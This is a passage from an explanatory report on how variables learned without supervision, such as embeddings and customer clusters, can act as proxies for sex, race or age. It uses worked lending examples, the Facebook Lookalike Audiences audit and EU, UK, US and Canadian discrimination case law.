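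These models often carry more information about sex than about illness. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) probed six models on 230,697 X-rays from a Boston hospital. The average AUC was 0.94 for sex and 0.77 for heart failure. For distinguishing Black from white patients, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 across models. The diagnoses barely depended on the linear signal for sex or race, so these figures are evidence of proxy capacity rather than proxy use.

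The evidence is more consistent for sex and age than for race. *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings* (2024) found that self-supervised embeddings of CT scans predicted sex and age very well and race less well. However, 94% of the patients were white, which made race hard to test. An earlier study of 1,296 chest X-rays, which Gichoya and colleagues discuss, reached an AUC of only 0.66 for race.

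*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* challenges the idea that models recognise race directly. Its models predicted age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, and these predictions remained accurate at other institutions. Predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The researchers concluded that the models were predicting race indirectly, by predicting other characteristics that differ between racial groups in their data.

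*SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 toolkit for analysing medical embeddings, gives some evidence that disease does not fully explain the signals of sex and race in embeddings. The signals persisted among patients with the same diagnosis. However, agreement between detection methods was moderate. In one large dataset, an average of 3.3 out of 10 methods detected race, not counting three others that always raised an alarm.

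The embedding tracks race under either explanation, but the consequences for an auditor differ. If it does so through local confounders, such as which patients a hospital admits, the tracking can weaken or disappear elsewhere, so a test at one hospital is weak evidence about another.

### Recommendations and conversations

Online behaviour is closer to the data that lenders and advertisers hold. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes a study in which Kosinski and colleagues reduced a table of 55,000 Facebook likes to 100 components, using a method closely related to PCA. They then used the components to predict a variety of user characteristics, none of which the compression method had access to.

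Recommender systems typically give each user an embedding based on the films or products that the user chose. If men and women choose differently on average, the embedding will reveal something about the user's sex. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) reviews earlier work in which researchers recovered private attributes from such embeddings. It also reviews a study in which researchers inferred users' gender from their ratings after only a small set of users had disclosed their gender.

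Some of the reported accuracies are hard to interpret without a baseline. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) inferred users' characteristics from the items recommended to them. For MovieLens, a standard set of film ratings, the best accuracy was 76% for gender and 47% for seven age bands. But about 72% of the users in that dataset are men, so always guessing "man" would do almost as well. The age result is more impressive, because always guessing the largest age band would be right for only about 35% of users. The recommendation lists clearly contain some information about users, but much less about gender than a reader might assume from the 76% accuracy.

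Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word, which is self-supervised training. A user's hobbies, favourite food or cultural references can hint at age, gender or ethnicity, much as purchases do, and the model's internal features may combine these hints over a conversation. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a way to isolate this effect using two versions of 50 conversations, matched by topic. In one version, each of the user's five messages contains an implicit cue to race, gender or age, and in the other the messages are neutral. No message names the characteristic, so a systematic difference in the model's internal features between the versions must come from the cues.

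Planted cues may still be a poor guide to ordinary conversations. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) trained probes on the internal features that a language model produced in response to explicit cues about the user. The probes were almost perfect on similar examples but failed on characteristics that the model had inferred from natural conversation. The model seems to represent stated characteristics differently from those it infers from scattered hints. An auditor who trained a probe only on explicit statements could therefore wrongly conclude that the model does not track a characteristic.

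## How can a neutral-looking variable steer decisions against a protected group?

A learned variable that reveals someone's sex or ethnicity disadvantages nobody until a decision depends on it. Companies usually build such variables to use them, and Bingham and colleagues list customer segmentation and preparing data for later predictions among the common uses. The people who make the decision may not have built the variable and may know little about it beyond its name.

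### From a learned variable to a decision

The variable can become an input to a later model. Suppose a lender predicts default with logistic regression, which gives each input a weight, and one input is a yes/no column showing whether the applicant belongs to a cluster. If that column has a weight of 1.35, belonging to the cluster raises an applicant's estimated risk from 10% to 30%, with all other inputs unchanged. A reviewer would find the weight next to a name such as "segment_4", along with a true statement that the model uses no protected characteristics.

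An embedding can spread the same effect over many inputs. Revolut's smallest model, for example, represents each customer with 192 numbers. Suppose a protected group's average differs from everyone else's by 0.1 on each number, and the model that predicts default gives each a weight of 0.05 in the direction that counts against the group. Each difference then raises the estimated odds of default by about 0.5%. A reviewer would see 192 small weights on unnamed columns, but together the differences would raise the estimated risk of an average member of the group from 10% to 22%.

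A firm can also set prices or service levels directly by segment. In the running example, 60% of the protected group are in the cluster, compared with 3.75% of other customers. If the lender charged 9% interest in the cluster and 7% outside it, the protected group would pay 8.2% on average and everyone else about 7.1%. The reviewer would see a price list with two rows, and might have to ask another department how it formed the segments. Differences in service are even harder to notice, because customers who never receive an offer have no refusal letter to complain about.

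Ranking people by similarity can disadvantage a protected group without refusing anyone. A bank might offer a cheap loan to the customers whose embeddings are closest to those of its most profitable clients. Suppose the similarity scores follow a bell curve in both groups, but the average is half a standard deviation lower in the protected group, which makes up 2,000 of 10,000 customers. An offer to the top half of the ranking reaches 34% of the protected group and 54% of everyone else. With the same scores, an offer to the top 500 customers reaches 1.9% and 5.8%, which makes the others about three times as likely to get it. The campaign's documentation would contain the list of profitable clients, a distance measure and the number of recipients, none of which mentions the protected group.

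Fraud teams choose whom to check using anomaly scores, which measure how far a customer is from typical customers. If 8,000 customers make no transfers abroad and 2,000 make ten a year, the average is two, so the larger group is two away from the average and the smaller group is eight away. The smaller group looks anomalous only because the larger group has more influence on the average. The distance coordinate in the self-organising map study is a score of this kind, so a fraud team might well use it. The reviewer would see a rule such as "manual review for the highest 1% of scores".

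A fraud check can delay a payment or freeze an account, and its result is added to the bank's records. Suppose fraud is equally common in two groups, but the bank checks one group three times as often, and its checks are no better than random at finding fraud. Its records will then show three times as many confirmed frauds per head in that group. A supervised model later trained on those records will reproduce the difference.

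In the running example, the lender's files might contain these documents:

| Step | Document | What a reviewer would read |
|---|---|---|
| Select the data | Data dictionary | Forty spending columns, none of them a protected characteristic |
| Form the clusters | Technical note | K-means on standardised columns, with each cluster's size and average spending |
| Set the policy | Credit policy | A stricter credit check for one cluster |
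| Decide | Letter to the applicant | The application did not meet the lending criteria |

Even if all of this is accurate, the reviewer wouldn't learn from it that 1,200 of the 1,500 people in the cluster belong to a protected group. Somebody would have to match the cluster labels with data on group membership to find out.

### The lender's refusal rates

After matching them, an auditor can count refusals by group.

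| | Protected group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| In the cluster | 360 of 1,200 refused (30%) | 90 of 300 refused (30%) |
| Outside the cluster | 80 of 800 refused (10%) | 770 of 7,700 refused (10%) |
| Total | 440 of 2,000 refused (22%) | 860 of 8,000 refused (10.75%) |

The lender could truthfully tell a regulator that it treats applicants from the same cluster alike. But an auditor who compares applicants only within clusters will miss the whole gap, an error known as included-variable bias.

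The cluster accounts for all 11.25 percentage points of the gap. Applicants outside the cluster face a 10% refusal rate, and being in it adds 20 points. This raises the protected group's average by 12 points (60% of 20) and everyone else's by 0.75 points (3.75% of 20). If the lender had ignored the cluster and refused 13% of applicants in each group, it would have refused the same total of 1,300 people, but 180 fewer from the protected group. The lender could point out that its policy also burdens people outside the protected group, since the 300 other customers in the cluster face the same higher refusal rate.

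The four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb in the United States, does not flag this gap. Under the rule, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The rule concerns hiring, but the same calculation works for loans. The lender accepts 78% of the protected group and 89.25% of everyone else, a ratio of 0.87, which is above the threshold. If the lender still refused 10% of applicants outside the cluster, it would have to refuse about 42% of those inside the cluster to fail the test.

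The result depends heavily on how many people the lender refuses overall. If the lender doubled both rates, to 60% in the cluster and 20% outside, it would refuse 44% of the protected group and 21.5% of everyone else. Members of the group would still be about twice as likely to be refused, but the ratio of acceptance rates would be 56 / 78.5, or 0.71, and the lender would fail.

The regulation allows a difference to count even when the ratio between the groups' rates is 80% or more, if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms. The lender's gap is about 13 times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The gap is also large in practice, because the lender refuses 225 more members of the protected group than it would if it refused them at the same rate as everyone else.

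The rule may soon lose its official standing in employment law. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the EEOC that the guidelines containing it adopt an unconstitutional reading of the law. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. By October the EEOC had sent a proposal to withdraw them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Auditors can still calculate the ratio regardless of its legal weight.

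### What a correlation implies about group averages

The lender's gap in cluster membership is one case of a general formula that Bingham and colleagues prove. Let s be 1 for members of the protected group and 0 for everyone else, and let p be the group's share of all customers. Let z be a learned variable with standard deviation σ, and r its correlation with s. If the average of z is μ₁ in the protected group and μ₀ among everyone else, then:

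|μ₁ − μ₀| = |r|σ / √(p(1 − p))

The proof needs only the definition of a correlation. The average of z over all customers is pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀. The average of s is p, and the average of z × s is pμ₁, because s is 0 for everyone outside the group. The covariance is the average of z × s minus the product of the averages of z and s:

Cov(z, s) = pμ₁ − p(pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The correlation r is this covariance divided by both standard deviations. The standard deviation of s is √(p(1 − p)), so:

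r = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀) / (σ√(p(1 − p))) = √(p(1 − p)) × (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ

Solving for μ₁ − μ₀ and ignoring the sign gives the formula.

For the lender, z is 1 for customers in the cluster and 0 for the rest. The cluster holds 15% of customers, so σ = √(0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 0.357. The protected group's share is 0.2, so √(p(1 − p)) is 0.4, and r is about 0.63. The formula gives 0.63 × 0.357 / 0.4, or 0.5625 with unrounded inputs, which matches the direct count of 60% minus 3.75%. Being in the cluster adds 0.20 to the probability of refusal, so the gap in refusal rates is 0.5625 × 0.20 = 0.1125.

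A low correlation can also mislead an auditor when the protected group is small. With r = 0.2 and two groups of equal size, the formula puts their averages 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the protected group makes up 2% of customers, the same correlation means a gap of 1.43 standard deviations.

Bingham and colleagues use the formula to work out how much harm a variable could do. They consider every rule whose output changes by at most L when the variable, z, changes by one unit. One such rule multiplies z by L and produces a gap of L|r|σ / √(p(1 − p)), so the largest gap that any of these rules can produce is at least that big. With L = 0.20, the lender's policy produces a gap of this size.

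Many other rules satisfy the same limit and do no harm. A lender that refused 13% of applicants whatever their cluster would have the same correlation of 0.63 but no gap in refusals. So would a lender that used the cluster only to choose the layout of its app. The bound concerns what somebody could do with a variable, or its proxy capacity. To establish proxy use, an auditor has to examine the particular system. Weerts and colleagues explain that the size of the proxy's coefficient indicates how much a linear model uses it, but more complex models require causal tests.

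If a variable is correlated with group membership, at least one cut-off on it will separate the groups unevenly, but not every cut-off will. Bingham and colleagues therefore claim too much when they add that any division of people by cut-offs on a correlated variable must spread the groups unevenly. Suppose half of one group score 0 and half score 3, while half of the other group score 0 and half score 2. The averages are 1.5 and 1, so the score is correlated with group membership. A cut-off at 1 puts half of each group above it, but a cut-off at 2.5 puts half of the first group and nobody from the second above it. An auditor therefore needs to check the cut-off that the firm uses.

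The example of a large gap, 1.6 standard deviations between two groups of equal size, is also somewhat too large. It comes from applying a formula for exactly two groups to a correlation of 0.80 from the survey data, but that correlation was with age, which has many values. If age and the variable both follow bell curves, dividing people at the median age lowers the correlation to 0.64 and the gap to about 1.3.

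### Facebook's lookalike audiences

Outside researchers have tested Lookalike Audiences, a tool Facebook (now Meta) offered to advertisers. An advertiser uploaded a list of people, such as its customers, and chose a country and an audience size from 1% to 10% of the population. Facebook then assembled the audience from users who shared "common qualities" with the people on the list.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook in 2018 over discrimination in housing advertisements. In the settlement a year later, Facebook agreed to change the tool for housing, job and credit advertisements. The new version, Special Ad Audiences, was not to consider age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, zip code or whom users said they were interested in. It could still consider country, region, profession and field of study, and Facebook said it relied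 on similarities in online behaviour. Blass doubted that excluding those variables would be enough, because the remaining ones could form a complex proxy for sex.

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether removing the fields made a difference. They used public voter records from New York and North Carolina to compile lists of people whose sex, age, race or party they knew. They uploaded each list and created one audience with the old tool and one with the new, each covering 1% of the US population. For sex and age, they then showed both audiences the same neutral advertisement for Google's search engine and used Facebook's statistics to record who saw it.

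Facebook did not report the race or party of the people in an audience, so the researchers estimated its makeup indirectly in North Carolina. In one example, Facebook estimated that an advertisement could reach 81,000 people a day from a list of 900,000 white voters, and 397,000 from a lookalike audience. When the researchers excluded the listed white voters from the lookalike audience, the estimate fell by 37,000 to 360,000. The audience therefore contained about 46% of the reachable white voters on the list (37,000 of 81,000). The researchers repeated the calculation with a list of 900,000 Black voters and compared the percentages, then did the same for Democrats and Republicans.

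| Uploaded list | What the researchers measured | Lookalike | Special Ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 women | Women among those who saw the advertisement | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 men | Men among those who saw the advertisement | over 99% | over 95% |
| 10,000 Black voters | Share of Black voters included | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| | Share of white voters included | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| 10,000 white voters | Share of Black voters included | 16.9% | 10.4% |
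| | Share of white voters included | 42.0% | 35.8% |
| 10,000 Democrats | Share of Democrats included | 51.6% | 42.2% |
| | Share of Republicans included | 31.8% | 25.8% |

Removing the fields slightly reduced the skew by sex but did not reduce the racial skew in the first test. Given a list of Black voters, the old tool included Black voters at 3.8 times the rate of white voters, and the new one at 5.1 times. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 separate lists for each race, the new tool's skew was slightly smaller than the old one's but still present. The pattern for age was similar. When the list contained people aged 18 to 24, the people who saw the advertisement had an average age of 21.9. When it contained people over 65, the average was between 57 and 63.

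The evidence on race is weaker than the evidence on sex. Most people in the audiences were not in the North Carolina records, so the researchers did not know their race, and they call the result suggestive rather than conclusive. They also deliberately made the lists extreme. Ten thousand randomly chosen women have little in common except their sex, so any search for common qualities was likely to find it.

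A further experiment was closer to what an employer might do. To get a list of Facebook's own employees, the researchers generated every possible address of two to five letters ending in @fb.com, 12.4 million in all, and Facebook matched 11,000 to users. For comparison, they made a second list of 11,000 users from random phone numbers. They created a Special Ad audience from each list and showed both audiences the same generic job advertisement. Men made up 88% of those who saw it in the audience based on employees, compared with 54% in the other. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48%, compared with 15%. An employer doing the same would have uploaded only a staff list, using a tool that Facebook had designed to avoid discrimination.

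Facebook's delivery system could add another skew after the audience had been chosen. With the random audience, 72% of the people shown an advertisement for supermarket jobs were women, and 66% of those shown one for jobs in artificial intelligence were men. Facebook holds an auction each time it can show somebody an advertisement, and one factor in the auction is how likely it predicts the person is to click or take another action the advertiser wants. If that prediction differs between men and women, the advertisement will reach more of one than the other, even when the advertiser has asked for both.

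Delivery also affects the test of the two tools. When a list had equal numbers of men and women, about 70% of the people in its lookalike audience who saw the advertisement were men. Sapiezynski and colleagues used the same advertisement for both tools, so delivery probably doesn't explain why the two tools' results were so similar, but it makes the absolute percentages less reliable.

### How far was the system unsupervised?

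Facebook did not publish how the tool worked, so outsiders can only describe possible designs. The tool may have placed users in an embedding learned from their behaviour and selected those closest to the people on the list. The embedding would then be unsupervised, and the list would be used only in the last step. Or Facebook may have trained a classifier to distinguish people on the list from other users. That would be supervised learning, with the list providing the labels, though the classifier could still use embeddings as inputs. In either case, predicting clicks in the delivery system is a supervised task.

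The audit is therefore good evidence that a tool based on similarity can reproduce a skew even after its designers remove the obvious fields. It is weaker evidence about unsupervised learning itself, because the researchers could not tell which stage carried the information about sex.

Accounts also differ on whether the fields were really gone. In a June 2022 lawsuit, the Justice Department alleged that Facebook had allowed the tool's algorithm to consider race, religion and sex. The department treated Lookalike and Special Ad audiences as one tool under two names. Sapiezynski and colleagues did not believe that Facebook had broken the earlier settlement, and saw the skew as a natural result of how complex algorithms work. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing. The parties settled, so no court decided who was right.

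### What Meta changed

Under the 2022 settlement, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing advertisements and to correct its delivery system. In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that Meta had stopped using the tool for housing and had built a Variance Reduction System, with court oversight until 27 June 2026. Meta later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements.

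The system compares the people who see an advertisement with the people who were eligible to see it. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, but 40% of views go to men and 60% to women, the variance is 10%, because 10% of the views would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. Meta agreed to keep the variance by sex at or below 10% in 91.7% of the larger housing campaigns, and the variance by estimated race at or below 10% in 81.0% of them.

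This target covers only delivery. If an advertiser's starting audience is 91% women and 91% of the views go to women, the variance is zero. The system would not have corrected the skew that Sapiezynski and colleagues found in the audiences themselves, so ending Special Ad Audiences for housing was also necessary to the remedy.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran pairs of identical advertisements with and without the new system. The system reduced variance, but advertisers paid more for each person reached, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. The researchers also found gaps in the settlement's terms. Because the target counts views rather than people, Meta can meet it by showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same few women. Meta can also reduce a disparity by cutting views for the better-served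 group without giving the other group more views.

Meta's Variance Reduction System relies on a learned variable, an embedding that summarises the potential viewer. Its model receives this embedding and the latest variance figures, but no individual's sex or race, and predicts whether raising or lowering the advertiser's bid for that viewer will reduce the disparity. These adjustments can shift views between men and women only if the embedding contains some information about sex, so Meta is using a proxy for sex to reduce a disparity.

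## When does the law treat a learned variable as discrimination on a protected ground?

Using a proxy for a protected ground is not unlawful in itself. Meta's system uses a proxy to narrow a gap between groups, while the hypothetical lender's cluster widens a gap. When a proxy leaves people worse off, EU and UK courts have to classify the result as direct or indirect discrimination. This classification often decides the case, because a firm can usually justify only indirect discrimination.

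### What a firm can say in its defence

According to Kelly-Lyth's *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (2023), the main exception to the EU ban on direct discrimination in employment is for jobs that genuinely require someone with a particular characteristic. In indirect discrimination cases, once the claimant has shown a disadvantage, the employer must show that the practice is appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim.

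The lender's aim of avoiding bad loans is probably legitimate. Necessity is harder to show, because a firm has to choose the least discriminatory option that works. Kelly-Lyth argues that a firm should use an equally accurate and less biased system if it can reasonably obtain one. The lender might have to explain why it relies on clusters instead of each applicant's own repayment history.

Some legal scholars expect algorithms to pass this test routinely. One of them, Philipp Hacker, argues that an accurate algorithm will usually be more effective than any human alternative. Kelly-Lyth answers with the example of an employer whose algorithm gives high scores to applicants who later receive good reviews and quick promotions. If the managers who write the reviews favour men, the algorithm may just be accurate at predicting their bias. Courts could therefore ask the employer to explain why the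 features behind the scores are appropriate, though existing case law may not require it.

A lender that uses clusters can't even start from accuracy, because k-means does not predict repayment.

### What the courts have asked

Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and two co-authors drew a two-part framework from European case law. A decision is direct discrimination if it relies on a criterion that is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic and that significantly influenced the outcome. The first part requires a strong form of proxy capacity, and the second requires proxy use. Weerts and colleagues offer the framework as the clearest basis for a claim, not as a complete definition, because the EU's Court of Justice has approached the question intuitively and sometimes inconsistently. None of the main cases involved a learned variable.

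In *Dekker* (1990), an employer refused to hire a pregnant woman. The Court of Justice asked whether the main reason for the refusal applied exclusively to one sex, according to *Case C-177/88 Dekker*, a summary from the Estonian human rights guide Inimõiguste giid. Only women can be refused a job because of pregnancy, so the refusal was direct discrimination. The employer could not justify it by the money it would lose during maternity leave.

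In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a council swimming pool was free for people who had reached state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. A man who had to pay, while his wife of the same age did not, complained of sex discrimination. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, asked whether he would have received the same treatment but for his sex (XpertHR, *Sex discrimination*). The council had meant to help pensioners, but a good motive was no excuse, according to the case summary *Result Decides Discrimination not Motive*.

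In *Maruko* (2008), a pension scheme for German theatre workers refused a widower's pension to a man whose registered partner had died. Its rules provided such pensions only for spouses, and Germany reserved marriage for couples of different sexes. According to the Court of Justice's press release, *A life partner of the same sex may be entitled to a survivor's pension* (2008), the refusal was direct discrimination on the ground of sexual orientation if surviving life partners and surviving spouses were in a comparable situation as regards that pension. The Court left a court in Munich to decide whether they were.

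In *Test-Achats* (2011), insurers used sex itself, rather than a proxy, to set premiums. The Court of Justice held that this was incompatible with equal treatment, even though sex helps to predict claims. The case shows that predictive accuracy is no defence to direct discrimination. If a court classed the lender's cluster as direct discrimination, the lender could not justify using it with default statistics.

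*WABE* (2021) combined two German cases about headscarves. In one, WABE, a childcare provider, banned all visible political, philosophical and religious signs at work. It suspended an employee who would not take off her headscarf and made another employee remove a cross. The Court of Justice held that the ban did not rest on a criterion inextricably linked to religion or belief, as long as the employer applied it to everyone, because every person may have a religion or belief.

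The other employer, a shop operator, banned only large and conspicuous signs. The Court held that this could be direct discrimination, since some religions require a large sign such as a head covering. Even if a national court found only indirect discrimination, the employer would have to show a genuine need for neutrality and pursue the policy consistently, and a ban that permits small signs isn't consistent. By analogy, a lender that checks one cluster more strictly than another with the same default rate would struggle to justify the difference.

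### Exact correspondence

UK courts apply a stricter test for the link, which they call "exact correspondence". Everyone whom the criterion disadvantages must have the protected characteristic, but the criterion need not disadvantage everyone who has it. The pension-age rule in *James* met this test because everyone it disadvantaged was a man, even though it disadvantaged only men aged 60 to 64. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) calls such a criterion an exact proxy and points out that deleting the protected characteristic from the data does not protect a firm that uses one.

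Weerts and colleagues read the EU test as looser. The shop operator's ban could also disadvantage people outside any religious group, such as someone wearing a large sign to express a political view, and the Court still thought it might be direct discrimination. The evidence for this reading is thin, because the Court said only that there may be direct discrimination *where* large signs are inextricably linked to particular religions, and it left room for a national court to find otherwise. Course slides by Robin Olivier describe the EU test more strictly, as covering a criterion that "can only affect members of the protected group".

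Another EU judgment, *Jyske Finans* (2017), suggests that the looser test has limits. A Danish lender had asked a loan applicant born outside the EU for extra proof of identity. The Court of Justice held that country of birth does not by itself establish a direct or inextricable link with ethnic origin, which depends on many factors. A cluster based on where customers send money would probably face the same objection.

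### The lender's cluster under both tests

The 300 people in the lender's cluster who do not belong to the protected group face the same 30% refusal rate as the 1,200 who do, so there is no exact correspondence. The 800 members of the group outside the cluster do not affect this test. If the 300 others had spent slightly differently and k-means had placed them outside the cluster, the correspondence would be exact.

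| | Original cluster | Changed cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Protected-group members in the cluster | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Other customers in the cluster | 300 | 0 |
| Refusals in the protected group | 440 of 2,000 (22%) | 440 of 2,000 (22%) |
| Refusals among everyone else | 860 of 8,000 (10.75%) | 800 of 8,000 (10%) |
| Exact correspondence | No | Yes |

The protected group is no worse off than before, but the lender may have lost the chance to justify its policy. A cluster of only 50 people, all from the protected group, would also meet the test, although it would cause about 10 additional refusals. Under a literal reading, the cluster would no longer meet the test if k-means added one person from outside the group.

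The figures in the changed example might still not persuade a court. Weerts and colleagues argue that a statistical match is not enough for courts, because the characteristic itself has to explain why the criterion applies to someone. In the US census data they use, 2,328 of the people recorded as a wife were women and three were men. They consider that category "almost certainly" inextricably linked to sex despite the three men, because the word "wife" is defined by sex. All 23 people born in Laos belonged to the same racial category, but Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would accept country of birth as a proxy for race on that evidence. The number is small, and nothing shows that these people would have been born elsewhere if their race had been different.

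The changed cluster looks more like the people born in Laos. In *James*, a statute guaranteed that men and women had different pension ages, but nothing guarantees that the lender's next customer with similar spending will belong to the protected group.

Under the looser EU reading, a claimant might succeed even with the original cluster if its defining feature were close to the protected ground. Regular donations to a mosque would be a better example than transfers abroad, because they are related to religion much as wearing a headscarf is. But the directive the Court applied in *WABE* covers employment, not loans, so the claimant would have to rely on national law. The UK's Equality Act does cover services.

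For the original cluster, a court would most likely consider indirect discrimination. The claimant would have to show that the policy puts the protected group at a particular disadvantage, but would not have to explain why the group is over-represented in the cluster. As Sargeant and Magnusson point out, UK law now also lets people outside the protected group claim if they suffer the same disadvantage. The 300 others in the cluster might therefore be able to sue as well.

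The second part of the framework, significant influence, is easier to satisfy here. The criterion does not have to be the main reason for the decision. If the lender had refused 10% of the 1,200 members of the protected group in the cluster, as it did elsewhere, it would have refused 120 of them instead of 360. But a criterion that is only part of the background is not enough. Weerts and colleagues imagine a woman who works at a women-only gym and loses her job for stealing from the changing room. She could not have stolen there if she were not a woman, but her employer dismissed her for theft.

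### When intent matters

In EU and UK law, a claimant can establish direct discrimination without proving intent, but proving intent is another way to establish it. The slides for Kelly-Lyth (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination*, quote a UK Supreme Court judge on the two ways direct discrimination can arise. Either the ground for a decision is inherently racial, whatever the motive, or the decision-maker's reason is "subjectively racial". The inextricable link belongs to the inherent kind.

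The analyst who produced fifty clusterings and kept the one that best isolated an ethnic minority would have treated people less favourably because of their ethnicity. That would be direct discrimination even if the cluster included 300 people from outside the minority, because an exact match between cluster and minority matters only when a claimant relies on the criterion itself. The claimant would have difficulty proving why the analyst chose that clustering.

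UK law also covers unconscious bias. Weerts and colleagues found no clear test for it in the case law that would apply to a machine, because judges infer unconscious reasons from the facts about a human decision. It is therefore unclear whether a learned variable could count as subjectively discriminatory when nobody at the firm considered the protected ground, even unconsciously.

### Complex proxies

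A cluster usually depends on many columns, so a claimant would often have to argue that the combination of columns is inextricably linked to a protected ground. The link is easy to explain in the example of the former boys' school, because only men could have attended before it admitted girls. Weerts and colleagues expect courts to accept at least a limited set of such complex proxies, but say it "remains to be seen" how far courts will go.

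Location data shows how a learned combination might qualify. Some advertising technology can locate a phone to the nearest metre, precisely enough to tell a women's toilet from a men's toilet in the same building. A system that groups people by the places they visit could therefore form a cluster that matches sex almost perfectly. A claimant could point to the toilets to explain the match, whereas a combination learned from forty columns of spending data may have no explanation that a judge would recognise.

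No court is known to have ruled on whether a variable produced by unsupervised learning is inextricably linked to a protected ground. One likely reason is that people rarely learn which cluster a firm has put them in, let alone who else is in it. Kelly-Lyth reports that scholars consistently identify opacity as the main barrier to lawsuits over algorithms. A US court might have decided this question in the Facebook case, but the parties settled.

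### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in the United States

In US law, disparate treatment generally requires either intent to discriminate or an explicit classification by a protected characteristic, so a cluster could correspond exactly to a protected group without its use counting as disparate treatment.

The leading case on intent, *Feeney* (1979), concerned a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for state jobs. *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) notes that 97.7% of veterans were men at the time. The Supreme Court held that the law was not intentional discrimination unless the legislature had chosen the preference "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it. *Feeney* applied the Constitution, which binds public bodies, while private firms are subject to statutes. Its test still contrasts clearly with *James*. A manager who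 knows that a cluster is mostly one ethnic group, and keeps it because it predicts defaults, acts "in spite of" the effect and so would not be discriminating intentionally under *Feeney*'s test.

*Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* (Swisher, 2026) describes the case of Derek Mobley, who is Black, over forty and disabled. He applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. A federal court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, but his disparate-impact claims were still pending when the essay appeared.

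A disparate impact claim requires no intent. The claimant shows that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, and an employer can respond that the practice is a business necessity. Swisher argues that when an algorithm uses a hundred features together, claimants often cannot say which practice caused the harm. The lender's cluster would be easier to challenge, because a stricter check for one cluster is a single, identifiable rule. A model with 192 embedding coordinates would be harder to challenge. However, Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, allows claimants to treat a whole decision process as one practice if they show that its parts can't be separated.

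Federal agencies have largely retreated from disparate impact since April 2025, when President Trump ordered them to give such cases low priority (Executive Order 14281). In July 2025 guidance for recipients of federal funds, Attorney General Pam Bondi condemned proxies only when they were chosen or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people by a protected characteristic. In a 2026 opinion, the Justice Department went further and called the approach of the employment guidelines unconstitutional. Federal enforcement therefore now concentrates on intent, which is especially hard to prove for a learned variable.

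Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so private claimants can still bring disparate-impact claims. Besides Mobley's case, Swisher lists a 2025 complaint that Sirius XM, a radio company, screened out African American applicants with software that used zip codes and educational institutions. In a 2023 housing case, a court let a disparate-impact claim proceed against the insurer State Farm over its claims-processing algorithms. Neither case settled whether a learned variable was a proxy for race.

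### One test in Canada

Canadian law largely avoids the problem of choosing whether to label discrimination direct or indirect. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *O'Malley v Simpsons-Sears* (1985) that a claimant under human rights legislation need not prove intent. In *Meiorin* (1999), a case about a fitness test for firefighters that disadvantaged women, the Court replaced the separate defences for direct and indirect discrimination with a single legal test. It extended that legal test to services later the same year.

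The claimant must first show that a protected ground was a factor in a disadvantage. The organisation must then show that it adopted its standard in good faith, for a purpose connected to its function, and that accommodating the people affected would cause undue hardship. The lender would therefore have to justify its policy in the same way whether or not the cluster included the 300 outsiders.

### What makes a variable a proxy?

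Legal scholars disagree about which variables the law should treat as proxies. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) count a neutral practice as proxy discrimination only if its usefulness to the firm comes at least partly from the harm it does to a protected group.

Prince and Schwarcz give the example of a life insurer whose algorithm charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to testing for certain cancer genes. Membership predicts claims because members more often carry those genes, so it is a proxy for genetic information. Black customers would also pay more on average, but Prince and Schwarcz would not call membership a proxy for race. Membership would probably stop predicting claims if the insurer took account of the genes, but taking account of race would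 make little difference.

The same check can be applied to the lender. The table shows two invented patterns of default.

| Share who default | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Protected group, in the cluster | 12% | 12% |
| Protected group, outside the cluster | 12% | 4% |
| Everyone else, in the cluster | 4% | 12% |
| Everyone else, outside the cluster | 4% | 4% |
| All customers in the cluster | 10.4% | 12% |
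| All customers outside the cluster | 4.8% | 4% |

In both patterns the cluster looks risky. In pattern A this is only because it contains many members of the protected group, and the cluster does not help predict default once the lender knows who belongs to that group. Prince and Schwarcz would call it a proxy. In pattern B the cluster predicts default equally well in both groups, so Prince and Schwarcz would not call it a proxy, even though the lender's refusals harm the protected group just as much.

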